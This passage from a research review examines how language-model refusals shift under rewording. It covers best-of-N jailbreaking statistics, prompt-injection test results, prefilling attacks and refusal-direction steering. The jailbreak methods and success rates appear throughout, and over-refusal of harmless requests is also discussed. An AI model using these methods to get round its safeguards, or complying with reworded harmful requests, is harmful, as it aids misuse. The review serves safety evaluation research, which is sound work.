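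The prompts are also borderline, because the risk filter discarded both the plainly innocent and the plainly dangerous paraphrases. Refusals should flip most easily on such requests, so ParaGuard's rates can't be applied to everyday use.

Anonto and colleagues' inference that refusals near risky wording are more coherent looks weak for another reason. Among Mistral's refusals, severe contradictions made up 27.8% of a risky-looking group and 59.4% of a group of close, low-risk paraphrases. But a second low-risk group had a rate of 27.3%, and, like the risky group, it shares few characters with its seeds. Overlap in spelling may therefore explain the difference better than risk does. Each of these groups contains only about 11 to 32 refusals.

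The share of seeds for which a model refused some versions and accepted others would be a simpler statistic and would answer the original question more directly. The study doesn't report this share, and it can't be calculated from the refusal totals. Mistral's 499 refusals could fill about 90 complete families of paraphrases, with no flips, or be spread over 499 of the 2,000 families, one in each. Qwen's refusals could also be concentrated or spread out in this way. ParaGuard's design is well suited to measuring flips, but its published scores don't show which model flips more.

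### How wording compares with other influences

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compares the effect of wording with other causes of refusals of harmless requests. The researchers asked 16 open models to classify texts, for example by how offensive they were, while answering as a person of a stated race, religion, gender or disability. They used nine prompts, which combined three phrasings with three degrees of insistence that the model give only the answer.

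The model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the stated identity and, last, the prompt. On the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and Qwen 2.5 32B never did. Prompts and identities mattered less in more capable models. Some of the prompts' effect isn't sensitivity to wording, because "only answer with the label" changes what would satisfy the user. Models tended to refuse more when they were free to explain themselves.

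*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) reports broadly similar results for harmful requests. Heverin took about 65 requests for malicious material that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had refused, wrote 25 variants of each and classified the replies by hand. GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the variants and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%. But at least one variant got partial or full compliance for 27.7% of the original requests with GPT-4o and 31.8% with GPT-4.1.

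The flips were concentrated in a minority of requests. If every request had had the same 4.4% chance of compliance on each variant, GPT-4o would have complied at least once in 25 tries with about 67% of them. The actual figure is less than half of that. GPT-4o refused most requests every time and complied with the rest about four times each.

In Heverin's tests, the type of content requested affected the models' responses more than the style of rewording, which had only a small effect. GPT-4o gave at least partial help with 16.0% of the variants requesting the text of a ransom note, and GPT-4.1 with 24.0%. Neither model gave any help with variants requesting malware code. A model that weighs harm would behave roughly this way, since a ransom note is less dangerous than working malware, but training data with more examples about code could produce the same pattern.

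Many of the variants changed the request as well as its wording. Some asked for more or less detail, and others asked only for a general, non-operational description. A model that refuses to write malicious material but describes it in general terms may be behaving sensibly, yet Heverin counts useful descriptive information as partial compliance. Heverin also reports no resampling of the original requests, so some of the flips may be chance.

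### Whether refusals are more fragile than other answers

Models also change their answers to ordinary questions when the questions are paraphrased. For *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, then gave every version to 34 models. On average, a model's answer changed between versions for 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the test. The researchers always took the model's most likely answer, so random sampling did not cause these changes.

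Among the larger models, the more accurate ones were also more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79. The correlation was negative among the smaller models, partly because some of the weakest gave the same wrong answer whatever the wording, so consistency alone is a poor sign of understanding.

Most models did worse on the paraphrases than on the originals. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found a similar decline, from 61.5% to 56.4% on average across six models. One suspected cause is that the original questions were in the models' training data. Similarly, if developers train a model on well-known harmful prompts, it may refuse the familiar wording more firmly than a new one. Its refusals would then depend partly on a shallow feature, the wording.

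Heverin's 28% to 32% isn't comparable with the upper end of Lunardi and colleagues' range, though the figures are close, because Heverin gave each request 25 chances to flip, while Lunardi and colleagues had six versions of each question, including the original. Counting individual replies gives a fairer comparison. About 4% to 5% of replies to Heverin's variants departed from refusal, and fewer than 9% of the clinical decisions departed from the model's usual choice after rewording. The models and tasks differ, but these figures don't suggest that refusals are especially fragile.

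A switch from help to refusal may be more noticeable than other changes in a model's replies, such as a slightly different metaphor about time, because the replies are otherwise so repetitive. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's replies to the same question exceeded 0.8. Even paraphrased questions produced some of the same phrases word for word.

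### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, using twelve templates that changed the instructions and answer format but not the questions.

Older scoring methods look for an answer in a fixed form. For multiple-choice questions, they may compare the probabilities the model gives to each option's label and ignore what it would write. When Hua and colleagues scored Gemma 2 this way on a set of school science questions, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another model judged whether each written answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point. The ranking of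 four open models also became much more stable.

The argument is fairly strong for refusals. A keyword detector can count a flip when two replies express the same decision in different words, which is one reason to be wary of ParaGuard's counts. The argument is weaker against Heverin's results, because Heverin read the replies.

It also explains swings in averages better than changes on individual questions. Hua and colleagues had people check Gemma 2's answers to 50 of the science questions under all twelve templates. For 14% of them, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others, but the model's overall accuracy hardly moved because these changes cancelled out. Across all six sets the share was 27%, and on a set of very difficult science questions it was 48%.

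*PersistBench* has the same limitation. Models' failure rates stayed broadly stable when researchers paraphrased 50 of the benchmark's samples, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate for one kind of failure went from 36% to 34%. But the model may not have failed on the same samples both times.

Other work also suggests that scoring is not the whole explanation. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that every model it tested, including leading commercial ones, was sensitive to prompt changes. But *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found that English rewording changed safety filters' verdicts by at most 1.4 percentage points beyond their own noise.

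Using a model instead of keywords to judge replies can still make the results depend on wording, because the judge also reads a prompt. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded the instructions given to four judges without changing their meaning. Three of them changed 3.5% to 7.6% of their verdicts beyond what simple repetition produced. The fourth, GPT-5.4 mini, changed 7% to 9%, but it also changed 6.8% when the instructions stayed the same, so the rewording probably had little effect. One judge often returned output that the software couldn't read, and counting those cases as changed verdicts would have raised its rate from 7.6% to 26.6%.

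Judges are least reliable on the requests that matter most here, which are those a model refuses on some tries but not others. In Jordan's tests, two judges agreed on 97% to 99.7% of replies to the opinion questions about institutions, depending on the model. On requests with mixed results, they agreed on only 85% to 94% of replies. A study of paraphrases should therefore have people read the replies wherever rewording appears to change whether the model refuses, even if a model judges the rest.

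## Success rates over thousands of attempts

A best-of-N test makes N varied attempts at a request and counts the model as failing on that request if it complies even once. The score depends only on the worst reply, so a model that refuses 9,999 times and complies once scores the same as one that complies every time. Engineers who design flood walls similarly need to know a river's highest level in a century, which can be far from its level on an ordinary day.

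The success rate at N is the share of test requests for which at least one of N attempts gets compliance. It can rank models differently from the single-try rate. Suppose model A complies with every harmful request 1% of the time, while model B complies half the time with a tenth of the requests and never with the rest. On a single try, model B complies more often on average, 5% of the time compared with 1% for model A. After 1,000 tries at each request, model A has complied at least once with nearly all of them, and model B with only a tenth. The single-try rate is more useful for predicting how many ordinary requests will go wrong, while the rate at 1,000 is more useful for judging what a patient attacker could get.

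### Ten thousand versions of each request

The best-known test of this kind is *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., December 2024). It sent leading models of the time 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. Each request was randomly altered in ways that preserved its meaning, and up to 10,000 versions were tried until one succeeded.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with one of the 159 requests (0.6%) when each was asked once in plain words. It complied at least once with 41% of them within 100 altered versions of each request, and with 78% within 10,000. Within 10,000 versions, GPT-4o complied at least once with 89% of the requests. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had complied with none of the plain requests, did so with 50%.

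An automated judge screened the replies, but the researchers read every apparent success themselves, so judge errors don't explain these results. They counted a reply as a success if it gave any relevant information, even if incomplete, though they say most successes were comprehensive. When a run had stopped because the judge wrongly flagged a success, they scored the request as a failure without resuming the run, so the rates after thousands of attempts may be slightly low.

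A request counts towards the 78% even if only one version in thousands worked. A tester who starts afresh 10,000 times can succeed even when each attempt has a very small chance of working.

Random sampling explains only part of the success, however. Hughes and colleagues also sent each request 500 times unaltered. Depending on the model, 500 altered versions succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as 500 unaltered repeats. With alterations, 24% of requests succeeded against Gemini 1.5 Pro, which implies about 7% without them.

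The alterations gave the models no new reason to help. If refusals depended only on the harm in a request, the altered versions should have succeeded no more often than the plain one. The difference suggests that either refusals depended partly on shallow features of the text or the models sometimes failed to recognise a harmful request in its altered form.

The researchers found no pattern in the successful versions and no significant relationship between the alterations and the subject of the request. Models shown lists of successful and unsuccessful prompts identified no difference between them. This makes a single obvious trigger, such as a keyword, unlikely, but a model's inability to describe a pattern is weak evidence that none exists.

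### Sending a successful prompt again

Hughes and colleagues then resent each successful prompt 100 times, unchanged. The average success rate on these repeats was about 20% across text, spoken requests and requests shown as images. For text alone it was about 30%, ranging from 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

When prompts that had succeeded once were sent again unchanged, they failed more often than they worked on every model tested, so a single success does not show that the refusal has vanished. Some of these failures may have been evasive or useless replies rather than refusals, but the usual outcome was still no harmful help.

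The repeats also suggest that an intermediate refusal probability doesn't always mean the request is borderline. When prompts that had succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet were repeated, its replies were split almost evenly on average between refusing and complying, yet the requests were plainly harmful. One of the paper's examples asks how to make and store chlorine gas at home. The reasons for and against helping with that are not nearly balanced, and random alterations to the prompt don't change them. A model can be near the boundary between refusing and complying because of how the text affects it.

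When repeated at temperature zero, most of the successful prompts worked either nearly every time or almost never. Their average success rate rose only slightly, to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hughes and colleagues conclude that best-of-N works by exploiting randomness rather than by finding prompts that reliably cause harm.

Some attacks are much more dependable than most. The research organisation FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reserves the term "universal jailbreak" for an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, as opposed to "a lucky one-off". FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding such an attack for each model it tested, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold. A model could comply with most requests once in 10,000 tries and still have no known universal jailbreak.

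### Repeated attempts on newer models

The models in the 2024 study are now old. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test in which the security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries. The attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use queries and none of the harmful ones. This looks far better than 78%, but the card doesn't give the number of attempts per query. The test also covered the model together with its safeguards, so a blocked attempt may reflect a filter rather than the model's own refusal.

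Anthropic also measured single replies from the model without those additional safeguards. The model replied harmlessly to 94.7% of harmful requests with no system prompt, and to 99.5% with the system prompt used on Anthropic's consumer site. The 5.3% of harmful replies without a system prompt can't be compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.6%, because the newer test uses different requests in seven languages and deliberately strict grading. The grading counted some replies that discouraged drug use as harmful because they included procedural detail.

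In another test, Anthropic gave the model 61 malicious coding requests ten times each, and it refused 90.3% of the time. Like other average refusal rates, this one doesn't show what share of requests succeeded at least once in ten attempts, which could be anything from about 10% to 97%.

The card reports both kinds of figure for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that the model reads while working for someone else. Resisting a hidden instruction is different from refusing a user's request, but the statistics work the same way. Gray Swan's attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The last column of this table shows the expected number of broken scenarios if all 40 had been equally vulnerable.

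| Model, with reasoning on | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once | Expected if all were equally vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | nearly 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | about 18 |

Attempts succeeded more than three times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Opus 5, but in only four more scenarios. For both models, the successes were concentrated in some scenarios, while in others all 200 attempts failed. This may be partly because the attacker made very similar attempts within a scenario.

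These results exclude a separate detector for hidden instructions. With the detector, the number of broken scenarios for Fable 5.1 fell to 18. Anthropic calls the test deliberately permissive, because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios and could try each one many times. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect, because the company running the model can keep a record even though the model may start afresh each time.

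A second prompt-injection test used attacks collected from public competitions. Fable 5.1's estimated failure rate was 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after fifteen. Opus 5's rates were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. After fifteen attempts, the strongest model from another developer had a failure rate of 9.2%, and most had rates between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's figures rest on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, so its true rate could easily be twice as high. Fifteen attempts are also too few to show how the failure rate would grow over thousands.

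### Why success rises slowly

The differences between scenarios affect the whole curve of success against number of tries. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each request its own probability of compliance, θ, and assume that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, with density proportional to

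θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1).

Its mean, α/(α+β), is the success rate on a single try. When α is below 1, many requests have probabilities very close to zero.

A request with probability θ survives *N* independent tries with probability (1 − θ)^*N*. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of requests expected to survive:

share surviving = [Γ(α+β) × Γ(β+*N*)] / [Γ(β) × Γ(α+β+*N*)].

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. When *N* is large, Γ(β+*N*)/Γ(α+β+*N*) is close to *N*^(−α), so

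success at *N* ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] × *N*^(−α).

Feng and colleagues run a simulation with the illustrative values α = 0.4 and β = 4, which were not measured from a model. The constant Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is about 1.69 and 100^(−0.4) is about 0.158, so the approximation gives a success rate of about 73% after 100 attempts. The exact formula gives 74%. The approximation fails for a single attempt, where it gives a negative number. The correct success rate for one attempt is the mean, 0.4/4.4, or about 9%.

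| Tries per request | Success rate when chances vary between requests | Success rate when every request has the same 9% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | virtually 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | virtually 100% |

If every refusal were equally firm, 100 tries would get past practically all of them. When firmness varies, requests with weak refusals succeed early, and those that remain are harder. In this example, the chance of compliance on the next try averages α/(α+β+*n*) among requests refused on all of the first *n* tries. It starts at 9% and falls to about 0.4% after 100 refusals and 0.04% after 1,000.

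The chance of success also varies widely between requests, so the 9% average is not typical. Half of the requests have a chance below about 4%, and 12% have a chance below one in 1,000, while 15% have a chance above one in five. A tester who retried a few of the least successful requests would get a very different impression of the model from one who retried a few of the most successful.

In the 2024 results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, growth in the success rate slows even more. If all 159 requests had been equally vulnerable, a success rate of 41% at 100 tries would mean a chance of about 0.5% per try, and 1,000 tries would have succeeded on more than 99% of the requests. But even 10,000 tries succeeded on only 78%. The share of requests with no successful try fell from 59% to 22% as the number of tries rose a hundredfold, giving an α of about 0.2. The runs that false alarms cut short explain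 some of the slowdown, but probably not such a large gap.

### Which refusals are firm

Requests that took many attempts to get past one model's refusals tended to take many on other models too. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts each one took, and the rankings for different models mostly had correlations between 0.6 and 0.8. The correlations were only 0.3 to 0.5 for a model with an added defence called circuit breaking, which seems to strengthen refusals of different requests.

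The models might share rankings because they all refuse more harmful requests more firmly, because developers trained them on similar examples, or because some requests are harder to answer in a way that counts as a success. The study didn't compare the rankings with any measure of harm.

*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes much larger differences within one model. The speaker's team needed about five hours to get past the model's safeguards on a narrow set of biological misuse requests, but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful requests. The speaker attributes the gap to companies deliberately investing in protecting a few areas. Some of that protection may come from filters around the model.

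Developers concentrate this extra work on the misuse they consider most dangerous, so it tracks harm to some extent. But a general disposition to avoid harm wouldn't by itself make refusals thirty times as durable in the areas where a company had done that work. The gap is at least as consistent with a collection of narrower dispositions, strengthened to different degrees by training, as with a general one.

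### Forecasting from a hundred tries

Feng and colleagues tested whether they could use results from 100 tries per request to predict the success rate in 1,000 tries. They used the HarmBench requests, with three ways of generating varied prompts, two models and two automated judges. Their method was off by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method that treated the success rate observed for each request as its true probability was off by 12.0 points.

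The simpler method fails because it assigns a zero probability of success to any request that the model refused on all 100 tries, although the model will comply with some of those requests within 1,000 tries.

Their results also confirm that rankings can reverse as attempts increase. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random alterations did worse than another way of varying the prompts on a single try, but overtook it by the fifteenth and led by 93% to 75% at 1,000. The measured success rate also depended on the judge. For random alterations against Llama 3.1 8B, it was 98% at 1,000 tries with one judge and 88% with the other.

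A fitted α thus doesn't measure how firmly a model refuses requests in general. Feng and colleagues stress that their estimates describe a particular set of requests under a particular test and may change if the requests change. They also write in one passage that risk grows quickly when α is small, but their formula implies that it grows slowly. When α is 0.2, a tenfold increase in attempts leaves 63% of the previously unsuccessful requests still unsuccessful, compared with 40% when α is 0.4.

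The formula can't show whether any refusals are unbreakable, because a Beta distribution gives every request some chance of compliance, however small, so success approaches 100% by assumption. Hughes and colleagues suggest from their fitted curves that enough attempts might succeed on any request. But if a model has refused a request in 10,000 independent attempts, the chance of compliance on each attempt could be zero or almost 0.03%, and the data would look much the same.

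### Variation between wordings and between replies

In most best-of-N tests, every attempt uses a new version of the request and gets one reply. A success could then come from a favourable wording, an unusual reply to an ordinary wording, or both. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, separates the two by drawing *N* rewordings of each request and *M* replies to each rewording. If *p* is the chance that a reply to a particular wording is harmful, then for one request

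success at (*N*, *M*) = 1 − [average over wordings of (1 − *p*)^*M*]^*N*,

and the overall success rate is the average of this over all requests.

With one reply per wording, *M* is 1 and only the average of *p* matters. Very different requests can then produce identical results. The table gives three invented cases, each with an average chance of 1%.

| How the chance is spread over wordings | Success with 100 wordings, one reply each | Success with one random wording, 100 replies | Chance that a successful wording works again |
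|---|---|---|---|
| Every wording works 1% of the time | 63% | 63% | 1% |
| One wording in 10 works 10% of the time | 63% | 10% | 10% |
| One wording in 100 always works | 63% | 1% | 100% |

A standard best-of-N test can't distinguish a model where every wording gets past the refusal 1% of the time from one where a single wording in 100 always does and the rest never do. In the first case, the refusal doesn't depend on wording but occasionally fails, whereas in the second, the model responds consistently to each wording, but something about one of them switches the refusal off.

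The 2024 experiments suggest that real models lie between these extremes. Nearly half of the requests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet eventually complied with took more than 100 attempts, so their average chance of success per attempt was probably around 1% or less. If wording made no difference, a successful prompt for one of these requests would hardly ever work again. But successful prompts worked on an average of 46% of repeats, so some wordings were probably much more effective than others. Chance still mattered after the wording was fixed, since the same prompts failed on the other 54% of repeats.

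Tests at temperature zero also support this. At that setting, replies to a fixed prompt vary little, so most of the remaining variation comes from the wording. On text prompts, Hughes and colleagues found that setting the temperature to zero lowered the success rate after 10,000 attempts by 0.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Random sampling of replies evidently contributed much more on Gemini.

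Biroli describes both sources with an equation borrowed from the physics of particles escaping over a barrier. The chance that a reply to a given wording is harmful is

*p* = e^(−*a* − *h*/*T*),

where *a* is a resistance that belongs to the request under every wording, *h* is the extra resistance met by one wording, and *T* is the temperature. Neither resistance is negative here. If *a* is 2 and *h* is 3, the chance at temperature 1 is about 0.7%. A wording with no extra resistance would raise it to about 14%, and no rewording could raise it further. When Biroli repeated the test at five temperatures, *a* stayed roughly constant and the part due to wording changed in proportion to 1/*T*, as the equation requires.

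The experiments used 400 harmful requests and five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, including two versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, from before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. According to the fitted figures, that training lowered the average chance of a harmful reply to a typical request from about 49% to about 1.2%. It also made the relative differences between requests much larger. Before the training, requests one standard deviation either side of the typical one had chances of about 35% and 67%. Afterwards, their chances were about 0.2% and 7%, a ratio of more than thirty to one.

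These levels are rough because the main judge was inaccurate. When people checked a sample of replies from a smaller Qwen model, they found only 14% of the replies it had flagged to be harmful. For a stricter judge the figure was 79%, but that judge flagged far fewer replies. People also found harm in 3% of the replies that both judges had passed. Since the judges passed the great majority of replies, they may have missed more harmful ones than they caught.

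### Whether one exponent fits

In the formula from Feng and colleagues, the share of requests still refused eventually follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in tries leaves the same fraction of them refused. With an exponent (α) of 0.4, that fraction is about 40%. Biroli argues that no fixed exponent fits. In his data, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. A tenfold increase in tries leaves 79% of the remaining requests refused at an exponent of 0.1, and 1% at an exponent of 2.

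Part of that rise is consistent with the Beta model, whose exponent also starts low and climbs towards α. But the exponent should then level off, and Biroli saw no sign that it did. He attributes the difference to the firmest refusals. In his model, the logarithm of each request's average chance of success follows a bell curve, so fewer requests have extremely small chances than under a Beta distribution. Repeated attempts therefore overcome the firm refusals faster than a power law would predict.

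Biroli fitted both models to results from up to 100 rewordings and extrapolated to 10,000. His model's predictions of the surviving share were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 for both Qwen models he tested this way. The Beta model's were off by a factor of 1.7 for one and nearly 2 for the other. His model was also more accurate with the stricter judge and when he counted only the replies that both judges had flagged, so the main judge's false alarms don't explain its advantage.

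Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) report a different departure from the power law in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*. Success grew slowly with the number of samples in ordinary conditions, but exponentially when they added a prompt injection. Biroli suspects that exponential growth of this kind comes from the limited number of test requests. Once every request but the hardest has succeeded, the curve depends on that request alone, and the chance that a model refuses a single request every time always falls exponentially with the number of attempts. When he drew random subsets of his own requests, the exponential stretch began later in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

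His explanation doesn't directly address why injection changed the result for Halder and colleagues. Injection might have weakened all the refusals so much that the test reached its hardest request sooner. If so, both accounts could be partly right.

Biroli's evidence is narrower than the 2024 study's. For most of his rewordings, he added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model instead of rewriting the text. A smaller check with altered text gave similar results. He didn't test leading commercial models, because he lacked the computing power and their terms of service forbid it.

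## Where inside the model a refusal is decided

When a reworded request gets past a refusal, the model may have missed the harm or detected it and answered anyway. The reply alone rarely shows which. Researchers have begun to tell the two apart by reading and changing the numbers inside models, mostly small models that anyone can download.

### Three meanings of "shallow"

Researchers often call refusals shallow, but they mean three different things by it. The first is that safety training may mainly change the first few words of a reply. The second is that a refusal may depend on surface wording, such as an alarming keyword. The third is that a simple signal inside the model may control whether it refuses.

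None of these implies the others. A simple internal signal could carry the result of a thorough assessment, just as a jury's one-word verdict can follow weeks of evidence. A model could also assess every request carefully before replying, yet be unable to stop once it has started a harmful answer. Only dependence on surface wording is direct evidence of a shallow feature.

### Activations and directions

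A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list in a series of steps called layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. Each list defines a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is one way of moving through that space.

To find a direction associated with refusal, researchers compare averages:

*r* = (average activations for refused requests) − (average activations for answered requests).

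Suppose each token had only two numbers, and refused requests averaged (5, 1) while answered ones averaged (1, 1). Then *r* is (4, 0), so only the first number distinguishes the groups. A new request at (4, 3) is closer to the refused group along *r*, regardless of its second number.

This measurement shows only a correlation. To test whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers strengthen or weaken the activations along it, which they call steering, and check whether the replies change.

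Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions is typically around 0.016.

### The first few words of a reply

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 and Gemma before and after safety training. They found that the training had mainly changed the probabilities of a reply's first few tokens. A model trained this way is likely to begin its reply to a harmful request with a refusal, but if the reply begins some other way, little prevents the model from complying. They added that safety might also have depth in ways other than the number of tokens affected.

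*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested this weakness by giving models the opening of a harmful reply as if they had already written it. With 25 tokens supplied, refusal rates on one set of harmful requests fell from nearly 100% to below 10% for many models. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but was below 25% after 100 tokens.

However, the models could still detect the harm. When the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens of harmful text. A simple classifier that read only the activations at this marker told harmful replies from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy in many models.

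That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because by then the model can read the harmful text it has written. Two separate safety classifiers also caught 91% to 99.6% of such replies, depending on the classifier and the test set. The more surprising result is that information already present in the model had so little effect until the marker appeared. Training seems to have tied refusal to the start of a turn, so the model probably recognized the harm even when it didn't refuse.

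Other training methods can affect later parts of the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard training on pairs of better and worse replies with a version that introduced the examples in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the staged version suppressed unsafe replies 2.7 times as strongly, on average across three models. Shallowness in this sense therefore results from particular training methods, and developers can reduce it.

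### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that one direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal in the chat models they studied. Suppressing it largely disabled refusal on 100 harmful requests that the models had almost always refused. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests.

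Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that this direction is mostly distinct from the model's representation of harm. They examined activations at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt. A fixed marker between these tokens ends the user's turn. Some refusals disappeared when this marker was missing, which suggested that the decision might form there.

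The researchers recorded the model's typical activations for harmful requests it refused and for harmless requests it answered. They then checked which group's activations were more like those from the model's mistakes.

| The model's mistake | At the end of the request | At the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answered a harmful request | Closer to harmful requests | Closer to answered requests |
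| Refused a harmless request | Closer to harmless requests | Closer to refused requests |

The activations at the end of the request tended to reflect whether it was harmful, even when the model then responded wrongly. By the end of the prompt, they reflected what the model was about to do. The researchers used the activations at these two points to calculate one direction for harm and another for refusal. The cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

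Strengthening either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions did different things. To test whether they did, Zhao and colleagues described a user's request, asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". The harm direction should push the answer towards "Certainly" and the refusal direction towards "No".

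Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with requests about a cake and a bomb.

| Request | Normal answer | After changing the harm direction | After strengthening the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (strengthened) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (weakened) | No |

The harm direction changes the answer as a representation of harm should. The refusal direction is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it generally produces refusals without changing the model's judgement of harm. The cake example fits this conclusion, but it is weak evidence because the answer was already "No". In the bomb example, the refusal direction changes the answer to "No", meaning that making a bomb couldn't cause harm. A push towards refusing is unlikely to have made the model judge the bomb safer. More plausibly, as the researchers suggest, the direction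 promotes words that express refusal, such as "No". It may therefore represent a tendency to write negative words as much as a decision not to help.

The effect on judgements also varies between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that steering along a harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen 2.5 14B's judgements. For Llama 3.1 8B, the initial figure was 23%, but in a better-controlled test steering reversed none of the model's judgements.

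Refusal may involve more than one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B. Strengthening each one raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same pattern, though some directions needed more strengthening than others. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* reports one dominant direction in Llama 3 8B and several smaller ones, including some for role-play and hypothetical stories. Removing certain trigger words from harmful requests weakened these directions and got past the model's refusals, so at least some of those refusals depended on surface wording.

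### Missing the harm or failing to act on it

Because a model has separate internal signals for harm and refusal, it can detect harm in a request and still comply, or detect none and still refuse. Measuring both signals can therefore narrow down why a reply went wrong.

| Request | Reply | Harm signal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Complies | Weak | Recognition failure |
| Harmful | Complies | Strong | The harm signal did not lead to refusal |
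| Harmless | Refuses | Weak | Something other than harm triggered the refusal |
| Harmless | Refuses | Strong | The model mistook the request for a harmful one |

The third row is the clearest case of a shallow feature. In the second row, the new wording may have removed a feature that the refusal depended on, or added something that blocked it. The model could also be giving more weight to a good reason to help, such as evidence that the user is a toxicologist. Measuring the harm signal alone isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

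Zhao and colleagues found the second pattern, a weak refusal signal with a strong harm signal, in some jailbreaks. They built a detector from the harm signal and tested it on persuasive prompts that had elicited harmful help from Qwen2. It caught 75% of them, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe text. Qwen2 had therefore probably represented most of these prompts as harmful. For the other quarter, Qwen2 may have failed to do so, or the detector may have missed the signal.

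Other jailbreaks do seem to work by hiding the harm. *HARC* (July 2026) found that some types of jailbreak suppress the refusal signal while the model reads the prompt, and others suppress the harm signal. So when a model stops refusing after a request is reworded, whether it failed to recognize the harm depends partly on the rewording, and the same model can fail in both ways.

A recognition failure can also be temporary. The same study found that models registered harmful content while writing it, even when they had missed the harm in the request. If a model registers the harm halfway through and keeps writing, it has then failed to act on the harm signal. A tester who reads the signals only at the end of the prompt would miss this and record only a recognition failure.

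*HARC* trains the harm and refusal signals to rise together in both the prompt and the reply, because linking them only in the prompt would do nothing when the harm signal doesn't appear until later. The study reports a better balance of safety, ability and usability than six other methods, without more over-refusal. In *LLM-VA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues also found that models represent whether to answer and whether a request is safe as nearly perpendicular directions, and proposed aligning them. Both methods rely on the harm signal being more trustworthy than the refusal signal. If the harm signal itself responds to alarming words, a tighter link would make the model more consistently refuse harmless requests that contain them.

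Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages that refuses harmful requests less reliably outside English. The directions representing harm were very similar across languages, with a cosine of about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages. The change in activations that accompanied a refusal was almost perpendicular to the harm directions.

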